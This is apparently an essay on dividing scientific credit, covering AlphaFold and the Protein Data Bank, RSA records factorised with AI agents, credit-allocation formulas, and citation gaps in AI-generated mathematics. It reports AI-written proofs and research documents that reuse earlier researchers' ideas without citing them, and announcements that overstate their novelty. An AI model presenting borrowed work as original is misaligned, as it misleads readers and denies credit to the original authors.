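The main AlphaFold 2 paper, from 2021, has 34 authors and states that 19 of them contributed equally. Two of the 19, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The paper cites the Protein Data Bank through an article by the consortium that runs it, so one reference covers the work of tens of thousands of researchers. The archive's managers have estimated that a typical structure would cost about $100,000 to replace, which puts the replacement cost of the 170,000 structures at about $17 billion.

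DeepMind's researchers succeeded where others had failed with the same public data, which is a good reason to honour them. The experimenters had already received credit for their structures when they published them, and several had won Nobel Prizes. This defence works less well for the people who ran the archive. Helen Berman and other crystallographers campaigned for researchers to share their coordinates and for journals to require it, and the archive's staff check each deposit and put it into a standard format. Without them, thousands of papers would still have included pictures of proteins, but a neural network would have had much less data to learn from.

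Differences in licensing make this worse. The archive puts its data in the public domain, so it can ask for citations but can't legally require them, while the licence for the public database of AlphaFold's predictions requires users to give credit.

In the earlier example, each of the 32 inputs was necessary, so each could be credited with the whole theorem. AlphaFold would not have worked without the collection of 170,000 structures, but losing any one of them would have made almost no difference, so each depositor could claim almost nothing. A scheme that calculates shares of credit has to handle both cases. In practice, it might be reasonable to credit the archive as a body and fund it accordingly, since dividing one prize among tens of thousands of people would give each of them very little.

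### RSA-260 and RSA-896

In September 2026 two engineers used AI agents to adapt the same free software, and each broke a record with it. They were factorising numbers from a list that the company RSA Security published in 1991 as a challenge. Each number is the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA encryption.

The fastest known approach for such numbers on ordinary computers is to look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target *N*. For example, if *N* is 1,649, dividing 41² by *N* leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. 41 × 43 is 1,763, which leaves 114 when divided by *N*. The difference 114 − 80 = 34 should then share a factor with *N*, and it does, because 34 = 2 × 17 and 1,649 = 17 × 97. For large numbers, the general number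 field sieve collects billions of useful relations and then solves a very large system of equations to find a combination that gives squares.

SciTechDaily credits the software, CADO-NFS, to a team in Nancy at Inria, the French national computing institute. Its developers had improved it partly by trying to break records themselves. In *Factorisation of RSA-704 with CADO-NFS*, Bai, Thomé and Zimmermann (2012) used a 704-bit number to find weaknesses in a program they had designed for 512 bits. Emmanuel Thomé and Paul Zimmermann were also in the group that factorised the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020. The announcement reproduced in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) named CADO-NFS in its second sentence and gave the computing time as about 2,700 core-years. As long as the developers were also setting the records, they could get credit for the software through the results.

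Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factorised the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. He first posted only one of the primes, with a joke about using pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* therefore credited Lu and suggested that he had tested primes one at a time, apparently without AI. It quoted Thomé's estimate that RSA-260 should be about three times harder to factorise than RSA-250, but outsiders could not yet know that Lu had used Thomé's software. Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in a database of primes dated the day after the announcement, also names only Lu.

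Lu explained the method on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a heavily optimised CADO-NFS and moved the slowest parts to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimated that sieving, the search for relations, had become about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods, and stressed that he had used no new mathematical attack. The summary names Lu, Devin and CADO-NFS, but nobody from the Inria team.

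Stephen Weis of Anthropic factorised the 896-bit number RSA-896 ten days after Lu's explanation. In a short early version of his announcement, *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) wrote that he had factorised it "with Claude" and named no factoring software. In a fuller version, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), he explained that Claude had adapted CADO-NFS for GPUs and managed the computation, which ran for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs between their regular jobs. The computation used about 30 GPU-years, a little over twice as much as Lu's. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December.

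Other people's accounts shortened the list of contributors again. The headline of Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) mentions Claude but not Weis or CADO-NFS. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) describes Weis using Claude to adapt "existing factoring software". That is accurate, but it gives no sense of the many years of research behind the software.

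The agents did real work, so leaving them out would be misleading. Still, Cognition sells Devin and Anthropic sells Claude, so each company had a commercial reason to mention its agent but not to mention Inria. EQP was a detail in its author's paper. Thirty years later, the newest program was in the headline and the older one was in the technical notes. Checking the result doesn't correct this, because anyone can multiply the two primes without knowing which software found them.

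## Can shares of credit be calculated?

Headlines could leave out the developers of CADO-NFS because nobody had to state how much of the record was their work. Several researchers have proposed formulas to quantify contributions like theirs. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but every formula depends on inputs that someone has to choose or guess.

### Dividing a paper among its authors

Derek de Solla Price proposed fractional counting, in which each of a paper's *n* authors gets 1/*n* of the credit. Two papers proved the four-colour theorem, the first by Appel and Haken and the second by Appel, Haken and Koch. Appel and Haken each get 1/2 of the credit for the first and 1/3 for the second, or 5/6 of a paper in total. Koch gets 1/3, and the three shares add up to two papers. Under full counting, the main alternative, each author gets credit for the whole paper, so the main AlphaFold 2 paper,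 which has 34 authors, yields 34 papers' worth of credit.

Equal shares are unfair when one author did most of the work. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) describes harmonic counting, which is meant to correct this by using the order of names. The author in position *i* gets a share proportional to 1/*i*, so three authors get 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. But mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, as Appel, Haken and Koch did, so harmonic counting would give Appel twice Haken's share of the second paper because his name comes earlier in the alphabet. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) lists many other rules, including one that gives the senior author twice the share of each other author.

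The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) describes what each person did, rather than calculating their share of the credit. It has 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, software, supervision and writing the original draft. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 848,841 papers from 2024 used it, or 22.5 per cent of those with full text in a large database. Some journals let authors specify whether a person's part in a role was "lead, equal, or supporting", according to Aries Systems' *CRediT Taxonomy Published as ANSI/NISO Standard*.

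CRediT contains no numbers, but some researchers have calculated shares from it by counting each person's roles. Suppose a postdoc fills three roles by having the idea, designing the method and writing the draft. A programmer fills one by writing the software. The head of the laboratory fills four by raising the money, providing the equipment, supervising and handling the administration. The head then gets half the credit, the postdoc three eighths and the programmer one eighth, even if the software was the only hard part.

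That is a poor use of CRediT, whose managers say it isn't even meant to define who counts as an author. It works better as a description for people to read. Computers still have trouble reading it because many journals print the roles only as a sentence at the end of the paper. Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* announces that publishers can include these roles in the records they deposit with Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications.

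All of these schemes leave out anyone who didn't contribute to the paper itself. Heesch worked out the method behind the four-colour proof, but he gets no credit for either of the proof's two papers under fractional, full or harmonic counting.

### Inferring shares from citations

In *Collective credit allocation in science*, Shen and Barabási (2014) tried to infer the shares of credit that colleagues had already given informally. They assumed that the papers people cite alongside a joint paper show whose work they consider it to be.

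To divide the credit for a paper, their algorithm finds every paper that cites it and then everything else that those papers cite. Each cited paper *j* gets a weight *s*ⱼ, the number of times it appears in a reference list together with the original paper. The original paper counts too, with a weight equal to its number of citations. Author *i* of the original paper then gets

*c*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ,

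where *A*ᵢⱼ is the author's fractional share of paper *j*. The last step scales the totals so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose five papers cite a joint paper by Ana and Ben, and those five papers also cite Ana's solo papers a total of five times. The joint paper has a weight of 5, which gives Ana and Ben 2.5 each. Ana gets another 5 from her solo papers, so she has 7.5 in total, or 75 per cent of the credit, and Ben has 25 per cent. If all their papers on the subject were joint, they would each have half.

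Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them, or 81 per cent, the laureates had the largest shares, even though the algorithm ignored the order of names. Albert Fert was the third of nine authors on the paper that won him a share of the 2007 physics prize, but the algorithm gave him 24 per cent of the credit and nobody else more than about 11 per cent.

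The method makes mistakes because it measures how often an author's other papers are cited alongside the paper in question. Steven Chu won a share of the 1997 physics prize for work in a paper with Arthur Ashkin and three others, but the method gave Ashkin 40 per cent of the credit and Chu 24 per cent. Ashkin had already published well-known papers on trapping particles with light, and people kept citing them with the joint paper. When the researchers left out everything published before the joint paper, Chu came first. The method also gave Alexei Filippenko the top share of both papers behind the 2011 physics prize, mainly because he was an author of both.

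The pulsar discovery is a harder case to judge. Antony Hewish won a Nobel Prize for it in 1974, and many people think that his student Jocelyn Bell, the second of the paper's five authors, should have shared the prize. The algorithm gave Hewish 25 per cent of the credit and Bell 19 per cent, slightly less than the third author. Shen and Barabási took this as evidence that the committee agreed with the scientific community. But Hewish was the established scientist, and a method that rewards a longer list of related papers would favour him regardless of who made the discovery. The method can therefore reproduce the Matthew effect without showing whether the effect was fair.

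The researchers acknowledge that their algorithm measures perceived rather than actual contributions, puts young scientists at a disadvantage and shouldn't be the only basis for career decisions. It also needs years of citations, which is a problem for priority disputes because they tend to start right away.

### Passing credit back

The computer scientist Daniel Katz proposed transitive credit, which extends beyond a paper's authors to the works and tools they used. *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (Katz and Smith, 2014) describes how it would work. Whoever registers a paper lists all its authors, helpers, sources, programs and datasets, and gives each a percentage of the credit. Every program and earlier paper has its own list, so its credit passes in turn to the people, works and tools on that list.

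Suppose paper C keeps 0.6 of its credit, passes 0.3 to paper B and passes 0.1 to a program. Paper B keeps half of what it receives and passes the other half to paper A. A and B then get 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 each, which adds up to 1 with the program's 0.1 and C's 0.6. If Weis had registered a list for RSA-896 that gave CADO-NFS 30 per cent, the program's developers would have received that share of the credit for the record.

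Credit shrinks quickly over several steps. If every paper passes back 0.4 of its credit, only 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, reaches the papers five steps back, and they share it. Work that many results depend on can still gather a lot. If it receives the full 1 per cent from each of a thousand results, it has about ten papers' worth of credit. If it receives only a tenth of that share from each, it has about one paper's worth. These totals depend heavily on the fraction passed back. At 0.6, nearly 8 per cent would arrive after five steps.

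Authors have an obvious reason to keep that fraction low, and the scheme lets them set it. In Katz and Smith's sample list for their own paper, each of them gets 25 per cent. Katz's earlier paper on transitive credit gets 30 per cent, a blog post by Smith gets 15 per cent and one of Smith's programs gets 4 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent goes to James Howison, whom they thank for discussions. They meant this only as an illustration, and the earlier paper did supply the central idea. Still, the list gives 99 per cent to the two authors and their previous work, and nothing to the designers of JSON-LD, the data format named in the paper's title.

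A group working on software citation later called transitive credit a valuable idea but left it aside because it concerns credit rather than citation, according to *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019).

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, doesn't depend on opinions about percentages. It is calculated from what each combination of contributors could have achieved without the others. If the contributors join one at a time, each adds some value on joining. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining.

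Suppose a result needs A and either B or T. A might be a new lemma, while B and T are two programs that can do the same calculation. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the result |
|---|---|
| A, B, T | B |
| A, T, B | T |
| B, A, T | A |
| B, T, A | A |
| T, A, B | A |
| T, B, A | A |

A gets 4/6, or 2/3, and B and T get 1/6 each. The lemma gets four times as much credit as either program because nothing could replace it. If all three were necessary, whoever joined last would complete the result, and each would be last in two of the six orders, so each would get 1/3.

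For a contributor *i* among *n*, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, and *v* is the value that a group could produce alone. Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties that seem fair. It hands out all the credit, gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing, and treats contributors with the same effect equally. And when two results are valued together, each person's credit is the sum of what they would get for each.

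This method keeps credit from depending on which input happened to arrive last. But if a partial proof is worth nothing, the 32 necessary inputs to the theorem still get equal shares.

The formula also needs a value for every combination of inputs. With 32 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and nearly all of them correspond to papers that nobody wrote. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, consider the Shapley value the natural solution in principle but reject it in practice for this reason. The Shapley value is easier to use when somebody has already assigned values to the individual pieces. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies it to Italy's national research assessment, where a group's value is the total score of the best publications it can submit. In one example, three researchers divide 45 points into 14.5,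 14.5 and 16.

Assumptions about what each group could have done can decide the shares in advance. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) considers how to divide payment among publishers whose articles supply an AI system's answer. Publishers might get equal shares, the first to report a fact might get everything, or each might be paid only for what the others couldn't have supplied. All three rules give Shapley values, but under different assumptions about what each group of publishers could have supplied. So someone who wants equal shares and someone who wants to reward priority can both appeal to Shapley's idea of fairness.

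### When unequal shares work better

Even a perfectly fair division of credit might not encourage the most useful research. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren showed this in 2011 with a model of how researchers choose problems. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) sets out the model in formulas. Each project *j* has an importance *w*ⱼ, and researcher *i* has a chance *p*ᵢⱼ of succeeding at it, independently of everyone else. Those who succeed at the same project split *w*ⱼ equally, and each researcher picks the one project that gives them the most credit on average. Society gets *w*ⱼ only once, however many researchers succeed.

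Suppose two equally able researchers can choose between a routine problem worth 3, which either is certain to solve, and a hard problem worth 10, which either has a 10 per cent chance of solving. If both choose the routine problem, they get 1.5 each. Moving to the hard one would bring only 1 on average, so both stay, and society gets 3. If one moved, society would get an average of 3 + 1 = 4.

Suppose colleagues give one of them 80 per cent of the credit whenever both solve the same problem. The other can then expect only 0.6 units of credit from the routine problem, and so moves to the hard one. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) notes that this amounts to a deliberate Matthew effect. Colleagues could also exaggerate the hard problem's importance. If they gave 20 units of credit for solving it, a researcher who tried it could expect 2, and one of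 the two would move without any favouritism. The main finding of *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) is that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that, in their model, dividing credit unevenly can always lead credit-seeking researchers to the best overall choice of projects. Their method ranks the researchers and gives almost all the credit for a shared success to whoever ranks highest. Each person then earns roughly what they add to the efforts of those above them. The lower-ranked researcher in the example may never receive the unfair 20 per cent, because the prospect of so small a share is enough to steer them to a different project. But that researcher then has a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing, despite being just as able.

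This isn't a good argument for the Matthew effect as it exists. Fame doesn't follow a ranking designed to spread people over problems, and finding the best arrangement is computationally hard even for someone who knows every chance of success. Equal division also does fairly well, since it never loses more than half the possible value. Carmon and colleagues found that a dislike of being scooped can reduce the loss further, because it also drives people away from crowded problems. If so, the exaggerated fear that Hill and Stein measured may do some good as well as harm.

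Rewards can also be both fair and useful. In the model in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016), rewards proportional to each step encourage researchers to share partial progress. Such a rule might have eased the dispute between Selberg and Erdős.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, found a conflict that applies more directly to earlier work. Suppose a mathematician can prove a theorem with her own clumsy argument, worth 1, or with a much clearer proof, worth 10, that derives it from somebody else's theorem. If the clearer proof's value comes entirely from the other theorem, the Shapley value gives her 1 for the clumsy proof and 0 for the clear one, so she publishes the clumsy one.

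They proved that this problem affects every rule that hands out all the credit, gives none to people who contribute nothing, and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions. Such a rule can base credit only on the route somebody took, not on other routes they might have taken. The example is extreme, because noticing that an old theorem solves the problem is surely worth something. But it explains why someone might rebuild a tool instead of using an existing one and sharing the credit.

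One solution is to divide the credit equally among everyone who would have contributed by any route. The mathematician then gets either half of 1 or half of 10, and so chooses the clearer proof. But people also get credit for work that nobody used, and large and small contributions earn the same. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to an ordinary reference list, which acknowledges relevant work without weighting it.

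### Weights, boundaries and gaming

Someone still has to set the weights, and the people who know a paper best are usually its authors. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried having language models set them instead. Their program divides a paper's credit among its sections, then among the paragraphs, and then between the passages about cited works and the rest. It then divides part of each cited work's share in the same way. In a test with 17 connected papers, a 2014 paper on machine translation received 47.5 per cent of all the credit that passed between papers, although only three of the others cited it. The 2017 Transformer paper, which had six citations, received 12.2 per cent.

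It is hard to say whether that is right. The researchers asked experts to choose the four most important references in each of 50 papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched an average of 1.72 of their four choices. But the experts often changed their choices after seeing a model's answers, so those choices weren't a firm standard. The program also treats a paragraph without citations as the paper's own contribution, so a physicist who used cosmic inflation without citing anyone would get credit for it.

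Shares of credit also depend on how contributions are divided. Suppose a result needs a lemma, an earlier theorem and a program, so that the Shapley value gives each 1/3. If the programmers release their program as two packages, both necessary, there are four inputs and the programmers get half the credit for the same work. Packages can be identified by name and version number, but there is no agreed way to count ideas. Selberg's inequality and the theorem that Erdős proved from it could be counted as two contributions, or as one contribution and a consequence.

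Any rule that affects careers will also change how people behave. Fractional counting gives authors a reason to leave a colleague off the paper, and full counting lets them add a friend without reducing their own credit. Under transitive credit, two groups could agree to give each other generous percentages. Shen and Barabási expect that authors might also try to manipulate their algorithm, but they think this would be realistic only for less important papers, where a few citations can change the result. An editor could look for suspicious numbers but has no correct figures to compare them with.

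### Giving AI systems a share

CRediT has no roles for AI systems. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that CRediT was designed for people, and the version in use dates from 2015. Hosseini and colleagues, who help manage it, acknowledge that it needs updating but say they lack the resources. They also worry that too many new roles would make it harder to use across fields.

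Developers of AI research systems have gone further. In *OmniScientist* (2025), every hypothesis or result carries a permanent record of who proposed, refined or approved it, whether human or AI. *Clarus* (2026) describes a system that uses such records to divide credit among research agents, and compares the outcome with equal shares. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) gives an agent credit for a hypothesis only if the records show that it produced, supported or coordinated that hypothesis, not merely that it took part in the same run. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues imagine an economy in which people and agents trade resources and receive credit for their contributions.

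Making these records during the work avoids having to reconstruct it during an argument, but the records don't show how much each action mattered. DiscoveryRSI's formula, for example, reserves a fixed fraction of the credit for coordination, and its designers had to choose that fraction. The records also begin when the project does, so they don't show which mathematicians' work a model learned from in training. Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate that.

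It is also unclear who would receive an AI system's share, since a model has no use for a job or a prize, although the company that sells it would benefit from the publicity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) nevertheless argues that there is a principled case for naming a system that came up with a decisive hypothesis, because leaving it out could misrepresent how the discovery was made. This is a reason to record what the system did, but not to assign it a percentage of the credit.

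Attempts to measure percentage contributions have not gone well, even for ordinary writing. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examined a score that estimates the human contribution to a text from how much information the prompt supplies. The same articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15 per cent when it had only what the user had typed.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) doubt that a numerical share of credit has a stable meaning in mathematics. Counting hours, lines of proof or original ideas would give different answers, and the contributions depend on each other. For example, a person might find a reduction that allows a model to prove a lemma, which then allows the person to finish the proof. Tian and Narayanan recommend describing who did what, and mentioning a short lemma prominently if it removed the main obstacle.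 A hiring committee would have to read these descriptions, because it couldn't add them up across fifty papers.

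## Do AI systems cite the work they use?

Tian and Narayanan recommend describing who did what in a proof. Such a description has to include the earlier papers that the proof relies on. When an AI system wrote the proof, the people who publish it may not know which papers those are. Mathematicians first argued about this over the problems that Paul Erdős left behind.

### Open problems with published solutions

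Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, so somebody may already have solved it in a paper that never mentions Erdős.

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of the open Erdős problems into ChatGPT, and "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. That October, Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found papers he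 hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

The search had helped the original authors, because Bloom could now list their papers next to the problems they had solved. But Weil's post credited the model with their solutions.

It is harder to assign credit when an AI system writes its own proof and somebody later finds an older one. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public page that records what AI systems have contributed to Erdős problems. Within months of Sawhney's search, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, and Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search. Tao wrote in January 2026 that in most cases where AI tools had produced a proof with existing methods, a solution later turned up in the literature. He was announcing an exception, problem 728, which an AI system had solved more or less on its own after some feedback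 on its first attempt. Even for that problem, people found similar results with similar proofs.

Problem 281, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved the same month, falls in between. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each one, you choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by it. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked about lists that cross out almost all integers whichever remainders you choose. They wanted to know whether some finite part of such a list must cross out all but a tiny fraction ε of the integers, again whichever remainders you choose.

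A reader of Bloom's site soon noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems. Claude Ambrose Rogers proved that a finite list leaves the most integers uncovered when every remainder is 0, so it is enough to check that case, in which you cross out multiples. Harold Davenport and Erdős himself published the other theorem in the 1930s. It implies that if the multiples of the whole list cover almost all integers, the multiples of a long enough finite part cover all but a proportion ε of them.

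GPT-5.2 Pro had taken a different route, and nobody had published a solution before, so its proof came first under the priority rule. The problem had been open since 1980, but that makes it sound harder than it was. Both theorems had been in print since the 1960s, and apparently no one had put them together.

### Ten results in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were solving problems that many specialists had worked on. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an unreleased version of its model Astra. The computing used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000. Astra produced the arguments, people at OpenAI used it to turn them into papers, and Astra then rewrote each proof in Lean. When papers are produced this way, somebody presumably has to find many of the references afterwards, by looking for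 papers that resemble the finished argument.

One result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions, a relative of the Kepler conjecture. OpenAI described its new upper bounds as reaching the "Cohn–Elkies threshold", a reference to a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. The method uses a function *f* that is zero or negative at every distance of at least *r* from the origin, and whose Fourier transform *f̂* is never negative. Suppose the centres of the balls form a regular lattice, with no two closer than *r* and one centre in every volume *V*. A standard formula then gives

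Σ *f*(*x*) = (1/*V*) Σ *f̂*(*y*),

where *x* runs over the centres and *y* over a second lattice derived from the first. On the left, only *f*(0) can be positive, so the total is at most *f*(0). On the right, nothing is negative, so the total is at least *f̂*(0)/*V*. If *f̂*(0) is positive, it follows that 1/*V* ≤ *f*(0)/*f̂*(0), which limits how many balls fit into a given volume. The same limit holds for irregular arrangements. The derivation is short, so almost all the work in such a proof goes into the function *f*.

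According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Astra's proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", and that this pointed to research misconduct.

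Another of the ten results is about groups, which are collections of moves that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if, roughly speaking, reshufflings of a finite set of points can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like. Combining two reshufflings has to give the right result at nearly every point, and different moves have to send nearly every point to different places. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example. If you arrange 1,000 points in a circle and let *k* stand for a step of *k* places, a step of 2 and then a step of 3 always make a step of 5, and steps of 2 and 3 from the same point never end at the same place. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra's paper constructed one that isn't.

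To prove that a group isn't sofic, you have to rule out every finite imitation of it, so it helps to know what an imitation must look like. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues found that Astra's key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Scientific American doesn't give their titles, but they may be a paper by Gábor Kun and a later one by Kun and Andreas Thom, since Thom co-wrote the 2019 paper. Kun proved that any finite imitation of a group with property (T), a strong form of rigidity, consists, after small changes, of pieces that you can't divide into two large parts by cutting only a few connections. Kun and Thom then studied the ways of reshuffling these imitations that preserve almost all the connections. Thom called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

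Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, but he objected to the press release, in which OpenAI originally said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". A reader would have thought that people had been stuck, when the two earlier papers had supplied the ideas that made it possible to produce a non-sofic group. One could defend the sentence on a literal reading, because neither paper had produced such a group. OpenAI later changed the wording.

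Miller's complaint was about the paper, so correcting the announcement didn't answer it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". They also promised small updates to the paper that week.

The charge of misconduct is hard to judge from public information. US federal rules, which apply to researchers with federal funding, define plagiarism as using another person's ideas, results or words without appropriate credit. They count it as misconduct only if someone did it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Miller says the omission was deliberate, but the missing citation doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the 2016 paper. Recklessness is easier to argue, since the company published nearly 250 pages of a model's mathematics and specialists found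 the earlier sources within days.

OpenAI stated in its announcement that "attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced", and that it would be misleading to list human authors for an AI system's proof. This reasonably divides credit between the company's staff and its model, but it leaves out the mathematicians whose ideas the model used.

Citations matter a great deal if AI systems mostly recombine existing ideas. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that most AI results in mathematics were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The new applications rely on techniques that other people developed, so much of the credit is given in the reference list. Some results don't fit this account. Physics World describes a model's proof of an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. The proof dropped the approach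 from probability theory that everyone had inherited from Erdős, and was less than a page long.

### The release of October 2026

Before its next large release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians in September about an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), they and the company agreed to set up AGMAI as an independent group instead. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had more than 100 solutions waiting for release by 21 September.

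AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they continue, it asks them to search the literature for ideas related to each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model came up with the ideas independently. Under this rule, Miller would be entitled to a citation without anyone having to find out whether Astra had copied his argument or reinvented it. The group accepted that models might not yet attribute ideas as well as mathematicians expect of each other, but insisted that companies do their best.

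A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* acknowledges the group's advice. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted what the company had supplied.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Cite the papers that introduced each idea | Manuscripts have reference lists; OpenAI promised to improve citations in future releases |
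| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a protocol for revising papers and citations |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Done for ten results |
| Have a computer check the proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, 372 at least partly solved |

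In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 16,576 references in OpenAI's manuscripts to the work of 9,399 people, or about 23 references per manuscript. The most cited author is the geometer Osamu Fujino, with 120 citations. But OpenAI often wrote several manuscripts about one problem, and Fujino's citations come from work on only 12 problems. Erdős has 78 citations from work on 40 problems, the most problems for any of the 50 most cited authors. Neither ranking shows whose work should have been cited but wasn't.

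Some mathematicians did find their ideas properly acknowledged. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Sauer reports that the trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. OpenAI's model had built on Sauer's work as Astra had built on Miller's, but this time readers could see the earlier papers in the solutions.

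The most famous manuscript in the release also gives a modest account of its own contribution. It proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the strongest result of its kind before the full hypothesis was proved in November. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, wrote on 24 October that other write-ups could be hard to understand and "can have incomplete citations". They started a public project to revise these write-ups and invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help. AGMAI had wanted companies to do this work before release, rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards.

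Missing citations also take longer to find than mathematical errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign in one manuscript invalidated it and two others that depended on it, and OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. A missing citation doesn't invalidate a proof, so the omission goes unnoticed until someone who knows the earlier paper reads the proof. With 722 manuscripts released at once, that could take years. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the size of the release, calling it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

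OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make its results look as new as possible. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the company had timed an earlier proof to coincide with the public release of the model that produced it. AGMAI strongly recommended that companies not use mathematical results to promote their models. A long account of earlier work makes a proof more useful to mathematicians but less impressive in an advertisement. The references in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper were already part of a larger dispute over credit.

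### Plagiarism, favouritism and invented references

Public disputes reveal only the missing citations that somebody noticed and objected to. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi looked for them systematically in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to search for earlier work that each one resembled. Reviewers usually judge how new an idea seems, and they are more likely to get this wrong if they don't look for its source.

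The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) followed the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The AI-written documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors did badly at catching the borrowed ideas. These detectors work best on copied wording, and a language model can easily describe the same method in new words.

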